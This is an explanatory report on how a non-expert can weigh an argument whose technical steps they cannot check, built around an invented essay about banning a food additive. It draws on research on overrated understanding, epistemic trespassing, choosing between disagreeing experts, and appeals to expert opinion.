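# How to judge an argument when you cannot check its weakest steps

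## The problem of steps the reader cannot check

People form many of their beliefs about medicine, economics, law and technology by reading arguments that they can only partly check. A patient deciding whether to get a booster vaccine encounters claims about immunity, and someone pricing a beachfront house encounters claims about sea levels. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions both decisions and observes that nobody has the time, or often the capacity, to become an expert in more than a very few domains. Philosophers study this problem in social epistemology, which concerns the knowledge people get from one another, and psychologists have run experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. In this report, a non-expert is a reader who lacks the knowledge to check a given claim, even if they are an expert in another field, such as a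 heart surgeon reading about bridge design.

In logic, an argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, give reasons for accepting another, the conclusion. A step is any premise or inference that the argument needs to reach its conclusion. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. For example, a reader with no chemistry can see that the argument "All ketones contain nitrogen; acetone is a ketone; therefore acetone contains nitrogen" is valid, but not that its first premise is false. Replacing "nitrogen" with "oxygen" makes the argument sound without changing its form, so a reader who does not know what a ketone is cannot tell from the text which version to believe.

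Few arguments outside logic textbooks are strictly valid. Usually the premises, if true, only make the conclusion probable, and the reader has to judge how probable. That makes inferences harder to assess, but a reader who follows every inference may still have no idea whether a premise is true.

### The example essay

Suppose a reader comes across a long, careful essay whose author wants regulators to ban a food additive. The essay is an invention, as are the additive and the disease. Its argument has five steps:

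1. Manufacturers brought the additive into common use some years before the disease began to spread.
2. The body converts the additive into a compound that, at the doses people eat, damages the lining of the gut.
3. A statistical model fitted to the health records of a large population shows that this damage, and no other difference between heavy and light consumers of the additive, accounts for the extra cases of the disease.
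4. A ban would cost little, because manufacturers can buy a substitute at a similar price.
5. Regulators should ban a substance that causes a serious disease when a ban costs little, so they should ban this one.

The reader can check step 1 against old product labels and published case counts, and step 4 against price lists. Judging step 5 takes only some thought about what regulators are for. The reader can also see how the steps connect. If the first three are true, the additive is a cause of the disease, and the last two then give a reason to ban it.

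Step 2 is biochemistry. If the author had written that the body breaks the additive down into something harmless, this reader would have found the sentence just as easy to read and as plausible. An educated reader may know roughly what could go wrong with step 3, though. People who eat a lot of the additive probably eat a lot of processed food of every kind, and the model has to separate the effects of the two. But to find out whether it does, someone would have to examine which variables the modellers included, how well the records measured them, and whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

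The reader has checked three of the five steps, and the conclusion depends on all five. The weakest step, the one least likely to be correct, could easily be one of the two left unchecked. How much this should lower confidence in the ban depends on how likely the reader thinks those two steps are to be correct.

### Misjudging one's own understanding

All this assumes that the reader has correctly identified which steps they can check. People are not especially good at that. The standard evidence comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

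In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. At the end they rated their understanding again. Across several variations, participants rated their understanding higher before explaining than afterwards. The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. If the pattern carries over to arguments, a reader of the example essay is more likely to overrate their grasp of step 2,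 which describes a mechanism, than of step 1, which concerns dates.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three later experiments that show how large the effect is and how much of it explaining accounts for. Their participants, whom they recruited online, rated six items, explained one, and then re-rated all six. In the second and third experiments a control group explained nothing and instead typed out a description of a bedroom. The mean ratings, again out of seven, were these:

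| Experiment | What participants re-rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| 1 | The five items they had not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 |
| 2 | The item they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| 2 | The five items they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| 3 | The item they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| 3 | The five items they had not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 |
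| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 |

These falls are modest, about half a point at most from starting values near the middle of the scale. Part of the fall comes from answering the same question twice. In the second experiment, ratings fell about half as far among people who copied text as among those who explained something. In the third, the drop for the explained item (0.21) was barely larger than the drop in the control group (0.15). The explaining groups also ended up smaller than the control groups, which suggests that some people gave up when asked to explain. Meyers and colleagues point out, however, that the effect was weaker in the experiment where more people gave up. The direction of the effect still seems secure. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered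 studies with 607 people.

More oddly, ratings also fell in the rows for items that participants had not explained. Trying to explain a zipper lowered people's ratings of their understanding of helicopters, and in the third experiment explaining one kind of thing lowered ratings for different kinds, such as how snow forms or how trade with China affects Americans. Failing to explain something seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general. It may not show them specifically what they don't understand, which a reader of the example essay needs to know.

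*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people overrate their understanding because they mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works generally wants to know how to pair it with a phone. A reader could similarly mistake knowing what step 2 does for the case against the additive for understanding the biochemistry. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments dealt with devices, weather and trade rather than the premises of essays. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests two other causes that apply more directly to reading. People may feel that they know whatever a search engine or an AI system could quickly tell them, and they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they believe its source is authoritative.

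Education only partly helps people judge what they understand. In the experiments behind *The Curse of Expertise*, more educated people accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls lay understanding coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists' understanding may not be so different.

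### Experts outside their own fields

People trained to judge well in one field can also go wrong by passing judgment in another where they lack that competence. Ballantyne (2019) calls this "epistemic trespassing" in his paper *Epistemic Trespassing*. His main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and did not find the benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

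Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret it. An outsider may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Many questions also need more than one field. Ballantyne calls these questions hybridized and gives the example of what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous, which paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether to ban the additive is also a hybridized question. A biochemist could check step 2 and still be no better than anyone else at checking step 3, and the essay's author is quite likely not an expert on at least one of the five steps.

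Ballantyne argues that people who realize they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence unless they can defend what they are doing. He considers three defences and thinks trespassers are rarely entitled to any of them. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is reasonable for astrology, but outsiders find it much easier to call a field worthless than to recognize one that is. The second is that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they need to explain why the debate is still going on. The third, which he expects to hear most often, is that their skills carry over to the other field.

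Ballantyne counters with a century of research on transfer, the use of old learning in new situations. Transfer works well between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, Cincinnati schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had first heard how water bends light needed fewer shots than the others to adjust when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Between less similar tasks, transfer often fails. Brazilian children who did arithmetic correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in school. But when Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school seniors conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the historians as a group did better than the students, although specialists in American history did better than historians trained in other fields. Similarly, a biochemist who has never worked on the additive is probably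 still a better judge of step 2 than a lawyer.

Ballantyne accepts that a mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine can ignore a test that takes several hours. But he doesn't think this shows that a single field's methods are enough for a hybridized question, because people who know a question is hybridized already have grounds to doubt that their own field's methods are enough.

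Ballantyne's claim that trespassing is common is less secure, since he supports it with examples and reasoning about interdisciplinary work but doesn't count cases. He also predicts that most trespassers will not notice they are trespassing, based on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize how little they know. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, some of that effect is regression to the mean (extreme scores on one measure tend to go with less extreme scores on another), and researchers dispute how much. Ballantyne's paper is about scholars, but *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, which he wrote with Dunning, applies the term "trespassing" to untrained novices as well.

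Ballantyne holds that trespassers can still safely assert conditionals of the form "if the other field shows that one thing is true, then another follows." The reader of the example essay can likewise say with some confidence that if steps 2 and 3 are correct, regulators should ban the additive.

### Truth, soundness and belief

Accepting that conditional is much weaker than believing in the ban. Readers often go from one to the other without noticing because they confuse three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument is sound, and how much they should change their own belief.

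An unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose that step 2 is wrong and the body disposes of the additive harmlessly, but that the additive feeds a gut bacterium that causes the disease. Regulators should then ban it, though not for the reasons in the essay. Refuting step 2 therefore refutes the argument but leaves the conclusion open. Because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, a reader with strong independent grounds for thinking the additive harmless also has grounds for thinking that some step is wrong, even if they cannot find it.

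How far belief should move depends on the reader as well as on the argument. The essay's soundness is the same for every reader, but someone who has checked all five steps has much better reason to be persuaded than someone who has checked three. On Ballantyne's account, when the second reader notices that they lack the evidence or skills to judge a claim, they gain a reason to doubt their own verdict on it, not evidence that the claim is false. They should therefore give little weight to a feeling that step 2 sounds right or wrong. Their belief might still move for other reasons, such as who wrote the essay or what biochemists made of it.

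### Four views

People who have thought about this give the reader four kinds of advice. The first is to find the right source and take steps 2 and 3 on trust. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policy makers, hold that people without technical knowledge can work out whom to believe even when they cannot judge what to believe. This raises what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem, which is how to choose between experts who disagree. The second is to judge the argument itself as far as one can, on the view that checking some steps and all the connections is worth a good deal. The third, more sceptical, is to give very little weight to an argument with crucial steps the reader cannot check, however good it looks. The fourth is to let informed opponents and checking procedures test the weak steps, and to consider what survives.

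These views differ on several points that evidence can help settle. How far to discount an essay that readers cannot check depends on how fast doubt adds up over several steps, and on whether technical language and padding (text that adds length or a technical tone but no support) make weak arguments look rigorous. Trusting the right source is good advice only if non-experts can pick the right expert. Leaving matters to opponents works only if hearing both sides helps a reader who can check neither. How well people assess reasoning written by AI systems is also disputed.

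## The case for trusting the right source

Deference means believing a claim because a trusted source holds it, without judging the reasons for it. People who defend it start from Levy's point that nobody can become an expert in more than a few fields. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding.

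Scientists depend on other people's evidence too. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment that 99 authors reported in an article of three and a half pages. One of them, William Bugg, told him that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find and measure 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or in cases like this only the group knows.

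The same reasoning applies to a reader who cannot check a claim. Hardwig argues that someone has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A reader of the example essay could therefore rationally believe step 2, the biochemical one, because a competent biochemist has done the research. This gives the reader a new reason to believe step 2, though it adds nothing to the biochemical case for it. Hardwig points out that if such reasons didn't count, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more. He thinks that someone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

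Hardwig concludes from this that, where experts exist, a rational layperson should usually not make up their own mind. They can raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether an objection is any good, and the layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right to them. The main exception is when the layperson has grounds to think the experts are biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Choosing a lesser expert by mistake is not a disaster in his view, since that expert will still know more than the layperson.

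### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig says less about what to do when experts disagree, such as when one biochemist supports step 2 and another denies it. Goldman (2001) takes up this novice/expert problem in *Experts* and considers five kinds of evidence a reader might have: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

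Goldman doesn't expect much from the arguments if the reader has to judge their content. Some of an expert's statements are exoteric, meaning that they lie outside the field and a non-expert may be able to check them. Many are esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and a non-expert cannot tell whether they are true. To get what Goldman calls direct justification from an argument, the reader needs to be justified in believing its premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. That is hard when many of the premises are esoteric and another expert disputes them.

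The reader may still get indirect justification by judging which expert knows more from the way the two argue. If the first biochemist answers every point the second makes, and the second never answers hers, the first seems more likely to be better informed, even if the reader can't tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman accepts this as a real but inconclusive sign. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

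Non-experts can often find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman thinks that if readers have excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on, they should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both experts have something to gain, and a bias that affects a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see. For instance, researchers competing for funds might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, which would make agreement within the field weaker evidence than it seemed.

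Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argues that even someone who cannot judge biochemistry can sometimes tell whether a biochemist has been right, because a statement can be esoteric (checkable only by experts) at one time and exoteric (checkable by anyone) at another. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On the day itself, anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who doesn't know how to repair an engine can tell that it runs again after a mechanic has worked on it. Repeated success of this kind is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. Once non-experts have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

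Goldman admits that non-experts will only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for example, can't look them up. This method also works badly for step 2, because people who eat the additive cannot see what it does to the gut lining. The biochemist would need to have made other predictions that they could check.

Goldman treats credentials and third-party appraisals as a form of agreement. Established biochemists, for example, certify a newcomer when they are satisfied that the newcomer has mastered their methods and knows, or at least believes, what they regard as the basic facts. So how much a doctorate should count depends partly on the weight given to agreement among experts.

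### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman shows that siding with the larger number of experts can be a mistake. His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Let H be the claim, X the fact that the first expert believes it, and Y the fact that the second expert believes it. The likelihood ratio for the first expert alone is:

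P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)

The probability that both experts believe H is the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does given that the first does. The likelihood ratio for the two together is therefore:

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The second pair of brackets contains everything the second expert adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first one believes, as a guru's disciple might, both probabilities there are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing new. The ratio is also 1 if the second expert goes along with the first 80% of the time whether H is true or false. The second expert's agreement counts in favour of H only if, given what the first expert believes, it is more likely when H is true than when H is false.

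Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts with even odds on step 2, and that the first biochemist accepts claims like this 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. Her belief then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Who accepts step 2 | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first biochemist | 4 | 80% |
| Also a second, equally reliable, who ran independent tests | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
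| Also a second who repeats whatever the first believes | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| Also a second who examined the first one's reasons, and would agree 90% of the time if step 2 is true and 45% if it is false | 4 × 2 = 8 | 89% |

A majority can even have weaker evidence than the minority. Suppose three biochemists accept step 2, but two of them are repeating the third, and two others reject it after separate tests. If everyone who did their own work is as reliable as the first biochemist, the combined ratio is 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, and the probability of step 2 falls to 20%. A reader who assumed that all five had worked independently would put it at 80%.

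Goldman thinks the second expert's agreement can add evidence if that expert reached the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or examined the first expert's reasons and looked for objections. Non-experts can sometimes reasonably assume that scientists do one or the other, since they expect scientists to criticize one another's work. But people in the same field often learn from the same few colleagues, so Goldman rejects the suggestion that non-experts should assume independence by default. He thinks they may be justified in siding with the majority when nearly all the other experts agree, but usually not when the experts are more evenly split.

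### Criteria for finding a consensus

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that people with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree.

She proposes ranking expertise from laypeople, through people with science degrees and scientists from other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. The weight given to someone's testimony should rise especially steeply once they regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field. A statistician assessing another field's use of statistics ranks above other outside scientists but below those who trained in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, selective use of evidence and persistent misrepresentation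 of opponents.

Anderson also wants readers to check whether experts answer to other researchers. It counts against someone if they refuse without good reason to share data, or take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts. Another bad sign is repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without responding to the refutation. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and claims that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader can see that this is not a reply without knowing any anatomy. If the denier had instead replied with a false objection, such as that some of the animals were reptiles, the reader could not have caught the error with this test.

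Anderson suggests checking for a consensus in reviews of the research literature, surveys of experts, and reports from bodies such as national academies of science. If trustworthy experts agree, laypeople should accept what they say despite a few dissenters or discovered errors. Until there is a consensus, laypeople should suspend judgment.

Anderson tries this out on climate change, starting from Wikipedia. She found a survey of peer-reviewed papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97% agreed that human activity was a significant contributor. On the other side was a petition with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. A reader could have found all this without understanding a climate model. But climate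 change is a relatively easy case because the experts overwhelmingly agreed. Anderson also cites polls showing that many Americans were wrong about what scientists thought, so being able to find the information isn't enough.

### How much a reader's own view should count

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should believe what an idealized consensus of experts would support, and should give their own impression no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person.

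His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other everything they think relevant, but Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and should settle on 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should do the same. Adam shouldn't move back toward his own view because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, since that is already part of the reason he said 80% and he would be counting it twice.

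A reader is not the equal of a subject expert. Lewis compares the reader's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. After reading the atomic clock, someone learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial. He is also unimpressed by people who think they have found a decisive argument the experts missed. A poll of 38 economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether minimum wages would destroy jobs for low-skilled workers, even though an introductory economics course can make it seem obvious that minimum wages destroy jobs. The economists all know the introductory argument, so presumably they know other things as well. It isn't enough to show that the experts are biased, because readers may have the same bias and will usually know less.

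Lewis's averaging works for Adam and Beatrice because they share all their evidence. It would be the wrong rule for the two biochemists, whose independent tests each support 80% confidence but together support 94%. Deference can also distort the average. Later in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis considers what happens if Beatrice moves to 60% out of respect for Adam, and then Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages their stated views with his. Charlie gets 60%, but the average of their three original views is about 53%. Lewis suggests that people state their own impression separately from what they believe after taking account of others' views.

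In a public discussion with Lewis in 2018, Oliver Habryka, who works on the design of online discussion platforms, agreed with much of the theory. But he thought that people who simply tried to follow the experts would often do badly, because they first have to decide who the experts are. For example, theologians have thought about God a great deal and mostly believe, but it is unclear whether they should count as the experts on whether God exists. Lewis conceded that this was difficult. He noted that philosophers in general lean toward atheism while philosophers of religion lean toward theism, so people can choose the experts who will give them the answer they want. He still thought that most people would do better by deferring imperfectly than by relying on themselves.

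Habryka's other worry was that when everyone forms opinions by looking at everyone else's, mistakes spread, as in a market panic. He also gave more weight to general reasoning skills. His best evidence was the record of superforecasters, who often predict world events better than specialists despite having little specialist knowledge. He said that a friend's reasoning about whether Iraq had chemical weapons might change his mind considerably, because he would know the friend's methods but not the professors'. Lewis replied that readers should defer to superforecasters if they have the better record, but that most people are not superforecasters and neither are their friends. Hardly anyone would be swayed by a conclusion that a stranger reached after two hours of searching the web, and Lewis thinks people should treat their own two hours of searching the same way.

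They did not settle how far general reasoning skills can replace knowledge of a subject. Habryka has a point that learning how each expert reached their view would be better than averaging the experts' views. But a reader who cannot follow the biochemistry would have trouble doing that for step 2 of the essay. The forecasters' record also comes mostly from questions about politics and world events, which are not much like the question of how the gut reacts to a compound.

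### Whom to consult about the additive

For step 2, the reader would look for biochemists and toxicologists who publish on how the body breaks down food additives. A recent review of the research would be a good place to start. Following Goldman, the reader should ask who paid for the studies and whether several laboratories tested the compound or whether all the later papers cite a single test.

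The right sources for step 3 are epidemiologists who use health records to study diet and disease, and perhaps a statistician to check the model. If several teams reached the same result using the same records, they may all have made the same mistake. Agreement from a team that studied a different population would be stronger evidence.

Even if the biochemists agree on step 2 and the epidemiologists agree on step 3, the reader still doesn't have a consensus that the additive causes the disease. The biochemists may have seen one kind of damage in the laboratory, while the model may use a blood marker that picks up several kinds. Someone has to know whether both steps refer to the same damage. In Hardwig's account of collaborative research, the person who draws the final conclusion relies on others for each finding but also knows that the findings together imply the conclusion. Here that person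 would need to know something about both fields, and the essay's author may be the only one who has tried to put the steps together.

If a food-safety panel with both kinds of expert has examined the whole argument, the reader can defer to the panel. If nobody has, the defenders of deference advise caution. Anderson recommends suspending judgment, and Lewis recommends putting little confidence in any answer. Hardwig also recommends suspending belief when experts are divided, and says that anyone who can't will have to form a belief on a basis that is admittedly not rational. The reader could try to guess what an ideal panel would conclude, as Lewis's view seems to suggest, but they would then have to judge for themselves how the biochemistry and the statistics fit together.

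Even if a panel agreed on the cause of the disease, that would not settle whether to ban the additive. Bennett argues in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that believing experts and following their recommendations require different kinds of trust, and that trusting their recommendations raises its own difficulties for non-experts. The decision also depends on steps 4 and 5, which the reader can judge without deferring to a biochemist.

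## The case for judging the argument itself

Hardwig thinks laypeople should usually leave it to experts to decide whether an argument is any good. The opposing view is that most arguments contain parts a layperson can assess, and that readers who defer too early miss what they could learn from those parts. *Evaluating scientific claims*, a Scientific American blog article, makes this case for science. A reader who can't interpret the raw data can often still check whether a scientist has said what to expect if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and whether the conclusion fits what the scientist then observed. They can also check whether the cited sources support the claims attached to them. In step 2 of the example essay, the reader could check whether the cited study is about this additive at all. The article acknowledges that it is harder to catch a scientist who reasons properly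 from invented data.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, makes this view precise by claiming that argument screens off authority. In probability theory, one fact screens off another if the second adds no information for someone who already knows the first. In his example, a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer matters, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

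Yudkowsky thinks that truth, argument and expert belief form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe the claims because they have seen the arguments. Let H be the claim, A the argument as judged by someone able to assess it fully, and E the fact that an expert believes H. Then:

P(H given A and E) = P(H given A)

An expert's belief is evidence that a good argument exists, and someone who already has the argument doesn't need that evidence. Yudkowsky could correct a small error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, who had decades more experience with probability theory, because algebra is right or wrong whoever does it.

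He doesn't think the equality holds exactly in practice. An expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging the strength of an inference can require intuitions that come only from long experience. Authors often also leave out much of what convinced them. So an expert's belief should still count a little, even for a reader who has followed every line.

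For step 2, the equality fails completely. The reader has the text of the step, T, but not A, because they can't judge whether the biochemistry is right. Suppose the author would have written the same sentence whether or not it was true, and whatever biochemists thought of it. Then:

P(H given T) = P(H)

P(H given T and E) = P(H given E)

Reading the sentence does not change the reader's confidence, so any change comes from the expert. In the earlier example, the reader would still be at 50% after reading step 2, and would move to 80% only after learning that the first biochemist accepts it. Yudkowsky allows for this by assuming a listener who can understand the technical arguments. He says that to anyone else they are just impressive noises.

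It therefore makes sense to apply the principle to each step separately. A reader who has compared prices for step 4 gains little from learning that the author is an economist, but should care a great deal whether any biochemist supports step 2. Readers who have read only T may mistakenly think they have assessed A. The experiments on explanatory depth suggest that this mistake is easy to make.

### Questioning an expert's word

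When readers can't assess a step, they have to take someone's word for it. But "an expert says so" is also an argument, and they may be able to assess that one. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets it out with two premises: a source is an expert in the subject that a claim belongs to, and the source asserts that the claim is true. The conclusion is that the claim is true. He calls this argument defeasible, which means that it is reasonable to accept for now but that new information can defeat it. He attaches six critical questions, which a reader could put to step 2 like this:

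| Question | Asked about a biochemist whom the essay cites |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is she as an expert? |
| Field | Does she study how the body breaks down food additives, or some other part of biochemistry? |
| Opinion | What exactly did she assert, and does step 2 follow from it? |
| Trustworthiness | Is she personally reliable? |
| Consistency | Do other experts say the same? |
| Backup evidence | Does she base the claim on evidence? |

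Once someone asks one of these questions, the conclusion is suspended until the question gets an adequate answer, and each good answer makes the argument stronger. A stubborn critic could then block any appeal to an expert by asking questions forever, so Walton divides the burden of proof. The person citing the expert must answer some questions, while others count against the argument only if the critic has evidence to back them up.

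An unanswered question takes away a reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. In one of Walton's examples, an astronomer named Bob says that Pluto is not a planet. If Bob is untrustworthy, his word is no longer a reason to believe the claim, though it may still be true.

For the essay, the opinion question may be the most useful, because the reader can often answer it alone. If the biochemist wrote that the compound harms gut cells in a dish at high concentrations, she has not said that it harms people at the doses they eat. The backup evidence question is harder, because a reader can find out that evidence exists without being able to tell whether it is good. Still, Walton recommends the questions because the halo effect of experts' statements leads people to give them too much credit and feel presumptuous about challenging them.

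### Whether an expert's word is a weak reason

In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) argues that a claim isn't significantly more likely to be true because an expert makes it. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. His best-known evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who did only slightly better than chance. He also reports that researchers reject about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals within a few years. At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff correctly diagnosed 95% of heart attacks when they followed a step-by-step procedure, but only 75% when they used their own judgment.

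Mizrahi doesn't think Walton's questions help. If other experts agree with the biochemist, the reader is relying on their agreement as well as on her word. If she has evidence, the reader can appeal to it directly. Either way, the reader isn't accepting the claim just because she says so. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to its barest form, leaving out the premises the questions are meant to test.

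Mizrahi's dilemma is of little use to someone who can't assess the evidence. He concedes that such a person might need the expert to explain it, and the reader of step 2 is in that position. He also says his claim does not cover appeals to agreement among experts, so it doesn't count against Anderson's advice about finding a consensus.

In the main reply, *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, Seidel (2014) points out that Tetlock studied predictions, which are riskier than reports of what a field has already established. Experts make both kinds of statement. Nearly all of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where so many factors interact that prediction may be unusually hard. A poor record in those fields doesn't show that chemists are unreliable about chemistry. Seidel also suggests that anyone no more reliable than chance isn't an expert, although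 he acknowledges that this definition could protect experts from any evidence against them.

Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, finds that last suggestion circular. He thinks the two disagree partly because Seidel uses "experts" to mean people who know the answers, while Mizrahi uses it to mean people whom others take to know them. Readers deciding whom to believe can see only who has the reputation, so Mizrahi's sense applies to them. But Hinton also thinks that Mizrahi's evidence concerns risky predictions rather than expert opinion in general, and that the comparison with chance is misleading. He quotes a review of Tetlock's book according to which the experts barely outperformed *informed* non-experts, a much higher bar than guessing. If 100 economists predicted next year's growth in the UK, Hinton would expect their answers to fall within about two percentage points of one another,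 closer than random guesses would.

Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, argues that novices guess, that guesses are right half the time, and that experts who do no better than novices are therefore no better than chance. The argument works only if the questions have two possible answers and the novices know nothing. His own first paper also cites a 1 in 12 chance that a physician's diagnosis will be wrong in a way that could do significant harm. That figure counts against him, because doctors choose among many possible illnesses, so if they avoid harmful mistakes 11 times out of 12, they are doing far better than guessing.

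Botting (2018) argues in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* that an expert's word can't justify more confidence in the listener than the expert has. If the biochemist only suspects that the compound is harmful, an essay that states step 2 firmly on her word overstates its support. Mizrahi objects that Botting confuses how strongly someone believes a claim with how well the premises support it, but a reader can apply this limit on confidence without settling that dispute.

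Mizrahi's general claim doesn't follow from his evidence, but the evidence is still a good reason to be careful, more so with step 3 than with step 2. Step 3 is a new statistical finding about health, and he says researchers often reject similar results within a few years. Step 2, on how the body breaks down a compound, is closer to established laboratory science, at least if several laboratories have repeated the tests.

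### A list of steps taken on faith

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, offers advice for people who want to act on an argument before they have checked all of it. He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to believe something for heuristic reasons, such as that people one respects believe it, as long as one is clear about doing so. But he recommends working out what the complete argument would be and keeping a map of the steps one hasn't done or is taking on faith. For the example essay, the list might look like this:

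- At the doses people eat, the body produces enough of the compound to matter.
- That amount of the compound damages the lining of the gut.
- The statistical model accounts for the other foods that heavy consumers of the additive eat.
- The health records measure diet and disease accurately enough.
- The result holds under other reasonable modelling choices.
- The damage in step 2 is the same damage that the model measures in step 3.

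Next to each item, the reader can write down who they are relying on. For the first two, it may be a biochemist the essay cites. For the last, it may be only the essay's author, so that item is a good one to get a second opinion on. If a statistician later reports that the model leaves out processed food, the reader can cross off the third item and see that step 3 has lost its support. Writing the list may also reveal an assumption the essay never mentions, such as that the substitute for the additive is safe.

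Shlegeris wants groups to work this way too. People should be able to say that one step doesn't persuade them without others treating this as a rebellion against the conclusion, and nobody should look like a fool for believing something on the word of people they trust. That seems right, but a list like this records only where the doubt is, so someone could write down all six items and still be far too confident in the ban.

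### Spot-checking the author

A reader can estimate how far to trust the unchecked steps by seeing how the author did on the others. Ravid, in *Epistemic Spot Check*, describes a method that a blogger named Elizabeth devised for books. The reader fact-checks a few claims from the opening pages. If many are wrong, the rest of the book is probably no better, and if nearly all are right, the author has earned some trust. Experts can do this well in their own field, where they will notice mistakes that a web search would miss.

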